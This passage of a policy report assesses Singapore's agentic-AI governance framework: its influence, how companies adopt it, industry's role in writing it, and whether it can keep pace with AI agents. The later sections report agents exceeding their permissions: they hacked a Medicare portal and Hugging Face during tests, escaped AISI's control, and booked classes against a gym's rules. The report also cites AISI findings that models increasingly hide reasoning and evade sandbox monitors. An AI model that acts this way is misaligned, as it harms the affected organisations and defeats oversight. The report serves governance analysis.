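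The 2026 edition includes a companion report on agents. It sets out ten principles, such as recording an agent's actions and making sure that people can interrupt it, and divides the work among developers, deployers and cloud companies. The report repeatedly cites IMDA's agent framework, but this is weak evidence of influence because IMDA helped steer the project and supplied much of its secretariat. The lead writers, however, came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. They took their starting list of dangers mostly from other sources, including a Chinese standards committee, several national cybersecurity agencies and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice.

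The Consensus would have real influence if governments and companies moved research money towards its priorities. A researcher could check for such a shift by comparing grants for those priorities before and after 2025, using similar topics that the experts left off the list as a control.

### Why other agencies give similar advice

Several foreign agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the data protection authorities of Britain, Spain and France, have published advice on agents that resembles Singapore's. None is known to have taken its advice from IMDA. Chmura describes the British, Spanish, French and Singaporean documents as part of a rapidly growing body of comments by regulators, and does not present them as borrowing from one another. The French authority linked its July 2026 note to talks with other privacy regulators from the G7, which does not include Singapore.

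The principle of least privilege shows how agencies can reach the same conclusion separately. IMDA tells companies to give an agent only the access it needs. OWASP and China's industry ministry give the same advice, and the ministry also tells companies not to give agents administrator rights. American computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle for ordinary software in 1975, so any competent security agency would apply it to agents without reading Singapore's framework.

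Singapore's more unusual terms are not reliable evidence of its influence either. OpenAI had already used "action-space" in a 2023 paper on governing agents, and researchers who train AI systems by trial and error had used it long before. In the same paper, OpenAI recommended ruling out some actions and requiring a person's approval for others. A foreign regulator that now gives this advice could have taken it from Singapore or OpenAI, or arrived at it independently.

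Companies can also give several governments the same advice. Google and Amazon both answered a US government request for information on securing agents, and IMDA consulted both, among other firms, on its agent testing kit. The two governments could make similar recommendations without reading each other's work, because both heard from the same companies.

NIST's case is more complicated because it has worked with IMDA on crosswalks, and each knows what the other publishes. But a NIST consortium published lessons on how agents use tools in August 2025, five months before IMDA's agent framework. In 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how existing methods for identifying users could apply to agents, a problem IMDA also treats as unsolved. The two agencies seem to be working on the same questions at the same time.

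Ideas may also reach Singapore from abroad. In May 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and abilities. Six months later, the Singaporean MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry of agents. Lau replied that the government would consider whether one might eventually be needed, and noted that China, the United States and Estonia were exploring ways to give agents trusted identities. The timing suggests that Tin's idea came from China but does not prove it.

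Casper and Mindermann call such overlaps "signals of convergence", and add that there is less agreement on agents than on older AI risks. Convergence helps companies, which can prepare one set of controls for several countries. But it makes Singapore's influence harder to establish, because other agencies would most likely have written the most sensible parts of its framework anyway. Stronger evidence would be a foreign document that used IMDA's four dimensions in the same order, or repeated one of its mistakes, as ASEAN did.

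### Was Singapore first?

MDDI's claim that the agent framework was a "comprehensive" world first is probably fair if it means the first broad guide from a government. OpenAI's paper was already two years old when the framework came out. ITU had published a standard on requirements and evaluation methods for agents ten months earlier, in March 2025, and Singapore's own Cyber Security Agency had released its addendum on securing agents in October. These documents are all narrower than IMDA's framework, which also covers management, staff training and what to tell customers.

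Being early gave Singapore a chance to influence others, but only for a short time. By the summer of 2026, officials who needed a model for agent guidance could also choose from American, Chinese and European texts. The 2020 framework could influence others more easily. ASEAN still found it useful when publishing its own guide four years later, perhaps because the advice on traditional AI had not gone out of date. IMDA revised its agent framework after four months, so anyone who copies it will have to keep checking for a newer version.

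## Do companies use the frameworks, and does their behaviour change?

More than 60 companies have commented on Singapore's agent framework, and companies have tested 30 AI applications in its sandbox. Much less is known about whether they run their agents differently as a result. No known published study compares companies' controls before and after they adopted the framework, or measures whether those that follow it have fewer failures.

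"Adoption" can mean at least five things. An employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment might have heard of the framework, sent IMDA comments on it, used one of IMDA's tests, added an approval step because of it, or wrongly rejected fewer candidates since.

| Measure | Best available figure | Date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | None for companies in Singapore | None | No known survey asks whether they have heard of the agent framework |
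| Participation in drafting | Feedback from more than 60 companies | May 2026 | Nothing about companies that did not take part |
| Use of a tool | 30 applications in the sandbox | May 2026 | No known count of downloads, or of companies that test by themselves |
| Changed controls | 14 case studies | May 2026 | No comparison with earlier practice |
| Fewer failures | None | None | Companies do not have to report failures |

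### Counting users

A company can follow the agent framework without telling anyone, so IMDA has no simple way to count the companies that do. Law firms have sent summaries to their clients, and in-house lawyers at large companies have probably heard of the framework, but small companies without lawyers may not have. Hong Kong's privacy regulator gets better data by asking organisations whether they have consulted its advice.

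IMDA could add a similar question to its own business surveys. It reported in October 2025 that 14.5% of small and medium-sized companies in Singapore and 62.5% of larger ones had used AI in 2024. Those figures cover every kind of AI and don't measure how companies control it.

In a survey for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), by the consultancy Deloitte, about one in five business and technology leaders said their companies had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,000 leaders in 24 countries, including Singapore, in August and September 2025. This was before IMDA published the framework, so the result could serve as a rough baseline. But the leaders were rating their own companies, and Deloitte sells advice on governing agents.

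Membership of the AI Verify Foundation is another possible measure. The Foundation started in June 2023 with more than 60 general members. In November 2026, its website named several new ones, including the casino resort Resorts World Sentosa, but gave no total. A total would be of limited use anyway, because companies join for different reasons. In the Foundation's *What our general members say*, the company ABV partly advertises itself by saying that membership reinforces its "role as an enterprise-grade safety layer for AI".

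More than 100 people from the AI Verify Foundation's community attended an event on making agents reliable, according to the Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*. A speaker from IBM said that most of its clients in the region were keen on agents that carry out several steps, but were limiting their autonomy for now. IMDA recommends the same caution, but companies also have their own reason for it, since an agent's mistakes can be expensive.

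The figures for AI Verify, the 2022 testing kit, are also weak evidence of use. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says the kit's first international pilot "attracted the interest of over 50" companies, including Dell and Hitachi, but some of them may never have run a test.

The sandbox figure is more useful because it counts applications that companies tested. Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that there were 30 applications in 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026, or about two a month. Singapore has more than 300,000 businesses, so if one in seven uses AI, over 40,000 do, and almost none of them have been through the sandbox. But many use only a general chatbot and have little to test, and others may run the free software themselves.

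Nobody seems to have counted the companies that publish their test results, but the number is probably small because the sandbox keeps results confidential. Google's trial with Singapore government agencies is one public exception. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) announced the findings on the same day as version 1.5 of the agent framework. The findings included problems as well as successes. According to IMDA, when testers set up a malicious chatbot, the agent in some cases opened arbitrary web addresses after being told to.

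There is even less information on failures. Companies sometimes mention their own figures. For example, Trust Bank's chief information officer told a conference in July 2026 that complaints had reached "single-digit" levels since the bank began using AI in customer service. Young does not report the period or the number of customers. A complaint count also leaves out customers who gave up or never noticed the mistake.

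International incidents cannot supply the missing evidence, because no one knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. They show that a company can help write good advice and still have failures. Google commented on the agent framework and advised IMDA on the agent testing kit. According to Chee, it was also among the developers that disclosed in 2026 that their agents had hacked other organisations. The incidents do not prove that the advice is useless, because Google's agents might have caused more harm without its controls.

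### Did the controls come before the framework?

The best information about what companies do is in the 14 case studies that organisations contributed to version 1.5. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) presents them as examples of how companies have "operationalised" IMDA's recommendations. One of the law firm's partners contributed to version 1.5. However, no organisation attributes a control to the framework in its case study, and several of the controls may predate it.

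The cases are also skewed towards successes. IMDA asked for examples that "demonstrate good practices" when it published version 1.0, so companies had no reason to submit failures. Some contributors report savings. Dayos, a software company, says it cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year when an agent took over its internal IT requests, and Cyber Sierra says it reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the 14 cases gives the agent's error rate or how often people overrule it.

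GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, provides the clearest dates. In October 2025, it gave two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, to its own employees only. They could use the assistants only on low-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

Three months later, IMDA published version 1.0, which recommended starting with experienced users, low-risk systems and trusted tools. GovTech had already set its limits by then, so it could not have taken them from the published version, though it may have seen a draft. GovTech may well have influenced IMDA instead, since version 1.0 refers readers to GovTech's guide to the risks of agents.

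GovTech may have taken some later controls from the framework. During the first phase, it began setting up central logging and a way to connect agents to approved tools, and it arranged for people to attack these safeguards to test them. IMDA does not give dates for these steps. By May 2026, GovTech was starting to extend the assistants to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

GovTech had also relaxed one control after learning from its own rollout that developers were approving a large number of requests. It let them choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without asking. Because GovTech is a government agency, even a clear effect of the framework on it would be weak evidence of the framework's effect on private employers.

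Tencent, the Chinese technology company, contributed a case about CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files freely but asks before it edits one, runs a command or connects to the internet. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy asks again if an approved command later looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language so that engineers know what they are approving.

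These controls closely fit IMDA's advice on checkpoints. They also resemble those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in 2025 already let users read files without approval, approve edits for a session and approve commands for a whole project. Tencent could have followed a competitor, or reached the same design because programmers stop using a tool that asks permission to open every file. The case study does not date the controls or report how often engineers reject a request, a rate IMDA now suggests tracking.

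The third case is Bank of Singapore, a private bank that is part of the OCBC group. Private banks have to find out how wealthy clients made their money, to avoid helping launder the proceeds of crime. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the client's source of wealth. The agents have narrow tasks, cannot start work by themselves and do not decide whether to accept a client. Employees check the analysis of the documents and approve the final memo.

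This case has no dates either, but binding law offers a simpler explanation for the human checks. Singapore's financial regulator requires banks to investigate the wealth of higher-risk clients. In July 2025, it imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions after a large money-laundering case, partly for poor source-of-wealth checks. Bank of Singapore was not one of the nine, but it would have known about the penalties, and it had good reason to keep a person responsible for the memo whatever IMDA recommended.

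The evidence is better for the sandbox than for the framework. As part of the sandbox, City Developments Limited, a property company, had Knovel test its internal agent for data leaks. The government's programme therefore arranged at least one test that might not otherwise have happened. IMDA describes how Knovel carried out the test, but not what City Developments changed afterwards.

In some cases, the framework may have influenced how companies describe their controls more than the controls themselves. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The first two criteria closely match IMDA's risk factors. Dayos may have used the framework to design its system, or may have used the framework's headings only when it wrote the case study for IMDA.

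The contributors are probably the wrong companies to study for the framework's effect, because most of them already had controls worth describing. If the framework changes behaviour, it is more likely to do so at a company that had few controls, read about GovTech's rollout and copied it, but no one has collected data on such companies.

### Industry's part in writing the framework

Version 1.5 acknowledges 62 contributors from industry and eight government agencies. The industry contributors include banks, consultancies, large cloud companies and start-ups that sell tools for controlling agents. Some have helped Singapore for years. The firms that IMDA consulted on AI Verify before 2022 included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the recruitment software company X0PA.

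AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro, four of the first five accredited testing firms, are also on the list. They advised on a document that recommends testing, and they now sell testing with the Foundation's approval.

The suggested reading shows a similar pattern. In version 1.0, 19 of the 35 entries (54%) came from technology vendors or consultancies, such as IBM, Microsoft and McKinsey. In version 1.5, 32 of the 51 entries (63%) did. IMDA credits only one entry in each list to a university. It also cites some of the same firms in the footnotes to the advice itself. For example, it cites the ride-hailing company Grab on making agents follow set procedures, and McKinsey on running them in isolated environments.

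A company can also benefit when official guidance mentions its technology. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework refers readers to OpenAI, Google and Alipay protocols for agents that make purchases. Google and Ant International, which runs Alipay's international payment service, contributed to that version. When Singapore launched version 1.0, Google welcomed it with a statement that promoted Google's own agent protocols, Computer Weekly reported.

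One reading is that IMDA went to the people who know how agents fail. Teo argued for this in July 2026, saying that the government had to learn from its partners' experience to have a "much better chance of improving our methods", according to Young. An official who has never run an agent is unlikely to guess that programmers will tire of approving commands, or that an agent will rely on an out-of-date policy document because it is still in the folder. Cyber Sierra discovered the second problem while developing an agent that answers security questionnaires, and solved it by recording which documents had expired and excluding them.

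The less favourable reading is that the companies the framework advises wrote much of it and left out whatever would inconvenience them. The framework has no numerical thresholds and no duty to report failures, and it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. No trade union or consumer association is among the contributors. One of the eight agencies is responsible for consumer protection, but no contributor represents the job applicants whom an AI recruitment agent might reject.

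The changes between the two versions support the first reading more than the second. After hearing from companies, IMDA also asked deployers to keep a central register of agents, measure how often reviewers overrule the agents, and prevent anyone from deleting records of failures. If industry had wanted only to weaken the text, the second version would probably have been shorter or looser.

Companies' interests also conflict, because a company that buys agents wants its suppliers to disclose how the agents work, while a supplier may prefer to keep this private. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD lets agents in its suppliers' software work only within that software. A buyer like MSD would probably welcome the new advice on suppliers' agents in Version 1.5.

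Companies can benefit from the extra controls they propose. A start-up that sells monitoring software, for example, gains customers when IMDA recommends monitoring. The additions do not include publishing test results or reporting failures to the government, which would expose companies to outside criticism. Version 1.0 did not include these measures either, so the feedback did not remove them. Companies may have argued against adding them, or nobody may have suggested them.

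IMDA could help settle the question by publishing the comments it received, as US agencies routinely do for proposed rules. Researchers could then compare what each company requested with what IMDA changed. If IMDA rejected most requests to soften the text, the practical reading would be much more convincing.

### What happened to other voluntary commitments

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had made public.

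The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without describing how. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies without commitments, so it could not show whether the commitments changed anything. A company with a high score may already have been following most of the practices, as GovTech was.

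Agent developers disclose even less about safety. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper et al., 2025) collected public information on 67 agents. Only 19.4% had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% had a reported external safety evaluation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents in more depth. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for four of the 13 most autonomous agents. The two indexes used different selection criteria, so their figures do not show a trend.

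These studies are a limited guide to companies in Singapore, most of which deploy agents that someone else developed. The White House signatories made a public promise, and journalists and researchers were watching. An employer in Singapore that uses a recruitment agent has made no such promise and attracts little attention, so it would probably disclose less. Its actual controls could be better or worse than the signatories' controls. It might have less expertise, but its job is easier because it can refuse to give an agent access to its email system.

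The agent indexes also matter to deployers, because IMDA advises them to ask suppliers what an agent can do and how it handles data. If a supplier has published no safety results, a small employer has to request them privately and may not get an answer.

*Responsible AI in Practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2026) is a broader study of companies more like Singapore's deployers. The foundation worked with UNESCO to collect 100,000 data points on almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. The study concluded that many companies are experimenting with AI faster than they are building accountability, skills and oversight. It covers AI in general rather than agents, and it too depends heavily on what companies disclose. Still, it gives reason to doubt that ordinary companies will follow good advice simply because it is available.

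The chemical industry's experience is a warning that voluntary promises may not lead to better results. American chemical companies started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used official records of toxic emissions to compare members with other companies. Members had not improved faster than the others, and may have improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no penalties for members that ignored it. Singapore's agent framework also lacks both, but companies cannot advertise membership of it, so a careless company has less reason to pretend to follow it.

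King and Lenox could do this study because American law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. No comparable record exists for AI agents.

### A study that could isolate the framework's effect

Comparing companies that follow the framework with those that do not would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it. Comparing the same companies before and after adoption is also flawed, because language models and security tools improve every few months and agents may become safer even without the framework.

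Researchers can reduce both problems by combining the two comparisons, a method called difference-in-differences. They would find companies of similar size that use agents for similar work. An outside tester would try to make each company's agent act without a required approval, and repeat the test a year later. Suppose the agents of companies that adopt the framework block 50% of the attempts at first and 75% a year later, while those of the other companies go from 50% to 65%. The adopters' rate rose by 25 percentage points, but 15 of those would probably have happened without the framework, so its estimated effect is 10 points.

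This estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the framework. It would be wrong if many adopters had just hired a new head of security, who both chose the framework and fixed the agents.

A randomised trial would deal with this better. IMDA cannot withhold a public framework from a control group, but it can choose which companies get help using it. It could recruit 400 companies that have few controls on their agents, give 200 of them, chosen at random, free help immediately, and help the others a year later. Random selection makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody measured. Another group could receive the same hours of general security advice without the framework, to show whether improvements came from IMDA's text or from receiving advice of any kind.

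The trial has to be fairly large. Suppose the true pass rate after a year is 50% for companies without help and 65% for companies with it. With 200 companies in each group, the trial would have about an 87% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 in each, the chance falls to about 22%, so the 60 or so companies that commented on the framework would be too few, even if they were typical.

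Real failures would be a poor main measure because serious ones are rare. If agents take a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and each company runs 1,000 tasks a year, 200 companies would have about 20 such failures a year. If the framework halved that to ten, researchers would have less than an even chance of detecting the reduction. The framework could also appear to make agents worse if it led companies to keep better logs, because they would then notice more of their failures. A standard test avoids this logging problem because the tester checks every company equally closely.

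The trial could underestimate the framework's effect if companies in both groups share suppliers. If Workday added better logs to its recruitment agent because one customer asked for them, every other customer would get them too, including those in the comparison group. Researchers could partly avoid this by putting all customers of the same supplier into the same group, though they would then need more companies.

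A cheaper study could start now with records that companies already have. Software often keeps a dated history of changes to permissions and settings. Version 1.5 was the first to suggest tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent, so researchers could ask companies when they started doing this and check the answers against their records. They would do the same for a few sensible controls that IMDA has never mentioned. If companies in Singapore started tracking overrules unusually quickly after May 2026, but didn't adopt the other controls unusually quickly, and similar companies in Australia showed no such change, the framework would be the most likely explanation.

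## Can voluntary guidance keep pace with AI agents?

IMDA revised its agent framework in less than four months, far faster than most legislatures could pass a law. But fast revision reduces harm only if companies change their agents as a result. The framework also does not address foreign developers' own experiments, during which the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened.

### The pacing problem

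Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than the law. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the argument to the American law professor Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 about successive waves of technical change. A legislature has to notice a problem, agree on a rule, pass it and give companies time to comply, and by then the technology may have changed. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of nanotechnology. Fifteen years after some experts insisted that only binding law could govern it, the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific law.

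Marchant (2019) argues in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that soft law eases the problem because its drafters can revise it without formal rulemaking. They can also try several approaches at once, address concerns outside any agency's legal powers, and write for users in more than one country. The last advantage matters most to a small jurisdiction that wants influence abroad. Thierer (2022) also favours soft law, but only as the "second-best option" now that legislating for new technology has become so difficult.

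Marchant acknowledges that only responsible companies follow soft law, and that some organisations use it to look as if they are dealing with a problem. Vague wording also makes compliance hard to measure. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. Singapore's agent framework would probably belong to that group, because nobody checks whether companies follow it.

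The more effective programmes had legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. For example, leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers or large customers could put similar pressure on companies that use agents. But Marchant warns that AI companies have little incentive to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Two years later, *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) still called for soft law to become "more effective and credible".

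Speed can also reduce legitimacy. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) notes that standards bodies can adjust norms faster than governments, but their process may lack transparency and democratic legitimacy. Singapore's framework has a similar weakness, since no trade union or consumer association contributed to version 1.5. A slower consultation might have included them.

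### How fast Singapore and the EU moved

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, version 1.0 to version 1.5 | 22 January to 20 May 2026 | 118 days |
| Version 1.5 to the agent testing kit | 20 May to 14 October 2026 | 147 days |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first bans | 21 April 2021 to 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, proposal to most other rules | 21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
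| EU AI Act, proposal to duties for recruitment systems | 21 April 2021 to 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU amendment, proposal to publication | 19 November 2025 to 24 July 2026 | 8 months |

The AI Act is an example of the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

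Still, the comparison exaggerates Singapore's speed advantage. The 118 days cover only the revision of a published text, not the time IMDA spent writing version 1.0, whereas the EU's figures cover the making of a new law. It is fairer to compare version 1.5 with the EU's amendment, which took about twice as long. The EU can therefore change binding law fairly quickly when it wants to, although this amendment mainly gave companies more time.

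A slow law can also influence companies before it applies. A recruitment software supplier that read the EU's proposal in 2021 had a reason to prepare and years to do so. Singapore's framework is voluntary, so it gives companies no deadline to prepare for.

Not all of Singapore's guidance has moved as quickly as version 1.5. The testing kit is a separate document, and by early December IMDA had apparently not revised the framework itself for more than six months. A taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats, which IMDA announced with the kit, expects to publish its guidelines in the first half of 2027, AsiaOne reported. Singapore's financial regulator plans to ask banks in 2027 what further guidance on agents they need. Josephine Teo has called Singapore's guidance "living MVP (minimum viable product) documents", according to GovInsider's *Agentic AI, quantum represent extraordinary moment in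 tech, says Singapore’s Digital Minister*, a description that will fit the agent framework only as long as IMDA keeps revising it.

### How fast agents and models are changing

In February 2026, Teo recalled that agents had "barely crept into the conversation" at an international AI summit a year earlier, and said they had since taken off. However, there seems to be no count of the companies in Singapore that use agents, let alone one that separates agents that need approval for every step from those that work alone. The evidence on autonomy is mostly anecdotal, such as the IBM speaker's remark that clients in the region were limiting how much agents could do alone.

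Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the framework is ahead of or behind the way ordinary companies use agents. If most employers still approve everything their agents do, they may not need some of the advice in version 1.5 for another year.

Changes in the models themselves are easier to track. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) answered questions in parliament about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was publishing test results for their successors, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. A company that installed a leading model when version 1.5 of the guidance came out could have replaced it by the end of the year.

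Small jurisdictions may also lack access to the AI systems they need to examine. MDDI said that the government had no access to Mythos and so could not test it. Officials had to rely on published evaluations and on partners with access. IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework 15 days after MDDI's statement. Fast revision is less useful if the people writing the guidance cannot examine the systems that make the revisions necessary.

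In the same answer, MDDI said it had not yet seen fully autonomous agents run a cyberattack from beginning to end, but called this "a matter of time". About 11 weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a test. The agents had done much of what MDDI said it had not yet seen, although MDDI was discussing criminals who use AI, and nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack.

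New abilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Almost nine months passed between version 1.0 of the framework and the agent testing kit, long enough for an ability that only a few companies' own services offered in January to become available to everyone. A company that runs a downloaded model also has to do its own monitoring, because the developer cannot see how the company uses it.

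### The agent incidents of 2026

When Ng Cher Pong launched the testing kit in October, he cited three recent incidents: the gym booking, the Marketplace sale in which Meta's Muse agent gave out the seller's address, and an intrusion into an Australian government system. The gym user worked for an Australian AI company and had used OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent also booked classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and that the user had never asked it to remove anyone from the waitlist.

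The intrusion was the most serious of the three. In June, an experimental OpenAI agent researching health costs entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had seen only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining. Both OpenAI and Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

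OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told Australia on 10 September (Chee, 2026, *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*). In October, Teo said no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent (quoted in Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). This is only slightly reassuring, because Australia had received no report either when OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

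In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). The agents copied four private code repositories and broke into OpenAI's own systems, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta then said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and Google reported a similar problem.

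Even AISI, a government testing body, lost control of its agents during a test of hacking skills. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed.

The table compares four of the incidents with the advice in Singapore's agent framework.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | Relevant advice | Does the framework address them? |
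|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | A private user | Few permissions; approval for unusual actions | No, it is for organisations |
| Marketplace sale | Meta, as part of its own service | Limited access to personal data; approval before sending messages | Yes, as a deployer, but the sale was in Canada |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in an experiment | Restricted web access; monitoring | No, the agent was still experimental |
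| Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a test | Isolation from real systems; monitoring | No, the agent was in a developer's test |

IMDA's advice itself was sound. After the Medicare incident, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Chee that an agent needs clear boundaries, and that companies must enforce them technically instead of relying on instructions. IMDA had recommended the same in version 1.5, before any of these incidents became public.

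But the right advice would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. OpenAI had already built monitoring systems that could have flagged the agents' behaviour more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The systems were not active at the time, according to a security executive whom Chee interviewed. Newer guidance from Singapore would have added nothing, because OpenAI already had the control it needed.

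The framework could do more to prevent incidents like the one on Marketplace, where a company offers an agent to the public and decides what it may reveal. Singapore would still depend on Meta choosing to follow the advice, including in Canada. Hong Kong's guidance, much of which applies to individuals, would have helped the gym user more, but the city's privacy regulator published it 15 days after the story came out.

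These cases attracted attention because well-known companies were involved or the outcome was strange, so they are not a representative sample. Ordinary deployers may have had many smaller failures that the framework could have prevented. Chee cites an Axios report that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, though many may have been much less serious than hacking.

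### Which advice has aged

Some of the framework's advice works less well than it did in January. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some weakened faster than AISI had expected in May. AISI tests leading models before their release, so IMDA could hardly have predicted this better.

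Companies often monitor an agent by having a second model read its actions and written reasoning. This works best when the agent has to write down its reasoning to solve a difficult problem. AISI therefore measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to iFeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model solved problems estimated to take about six minutes.

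A recruiter can compare a CV with a job description in a few minutes. The comparison with mathematics is rough because the work is different, but a model may well be able to rank a candidate without writing down what decided the score. The log would then contain a plausible explanation that leaves out the real reason. IMDA's advice was not wrong, since it had already warned that an agent's written reasoning may be unfaithful, but logging that reasoning for later review now gives a company less protection.

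AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

Watching what an agent does has become less reliable too. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. An employer's booking agent is unlikely to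 evade a monitor as well as this, but the trend is bad for any company that relies on a single monitor.

Limiting an agent's access does not require understanding its reasoning. The principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs, dates from 1975 and has held up better than the newer advice on reviewing an agent's reasoning.

But a sandbox is also a limit on access, and Mythos 5.2 got out of a weak one. More capable agents are better at finding flaws in the software meant to contain them. Before 2026, few people would have bothered to look for a weakness in a gym's booking system. Limiting access is still the right principle, but companies have to enforce it with better software and retest that software when they install a stronger model. IMDA already recommends a full review after a change of model.

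Human approval of irreversible actions also remains fairly effective if the system enforces it. The agent could still mislead the recruiter, who may see only the reasons it wrote down.

This suggests that IMDA does not need to revise the whole framework every few months. The advice on permissions and accountability could stay much the same for years, while monitoring and testing need more frequent updates. IMDA could publish those updates separately, so that companies do not have to reread more than 50 pages to find the changes.

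### Publishing, adoption and enforcement

The 118- and 147-day figures measure only how fast IMDA publishes. Nobody appears to have studied how long companies take to change their controls.

Faster publishing makes little difference if adoption is slow. Suppose a company needs a year to adopt each new version and IMDA publishes one every 118 days. Just before the company finishes adopting the next version, the advice it follows is 483 days old. Publishing twice as often would reduce that to 424 days, only 12% less. Shortening the company's delay to six months would reduce it to about 300 days. Free help with adoption might therefore do more good than another revision.

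Organisations can change quickly after a serious failure. AISI reported its incident in August and paused its riskiest tests of hacking skills. By 1 October, it had tightened its agents' internet access, had started monitoring tests as they ran, and was ready to resume most testing. But AISI has specialist staff, had help from Britain's national cybersecurity centre, and was reacting to its own mistake. A small employer that has read a guidance document and relies on a supplier's agent would probably take much longer.

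Enforcement is the slowest of the three. The EU's duties for recruitment systems will take effect more than six years after they were proposed, but they at least have a date, while Singapore's framework sets no date for enforcement. The indirect enforcement that Marchant recommends could arrive sooner. For example, an insurer could require tests of an agent when a company renews its policy. Accredited testers would make this easier, but the AI Verify Foundation took 149 days to name the first five after announcing its programme, and customers and insurers still have to ask for their reports.

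The Medicare case shows how much can depend on enforcement. OpenAI waited weeks after discovering the intrusion before telling Australia. A deployer in Singapore could wait just as long and still follow the agent framework, which does not recommend that companies report incidents to the government. It would have to report sooner only if a law, such as the one on data protection, required it.

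## When does voluntary guidance become a requirement?

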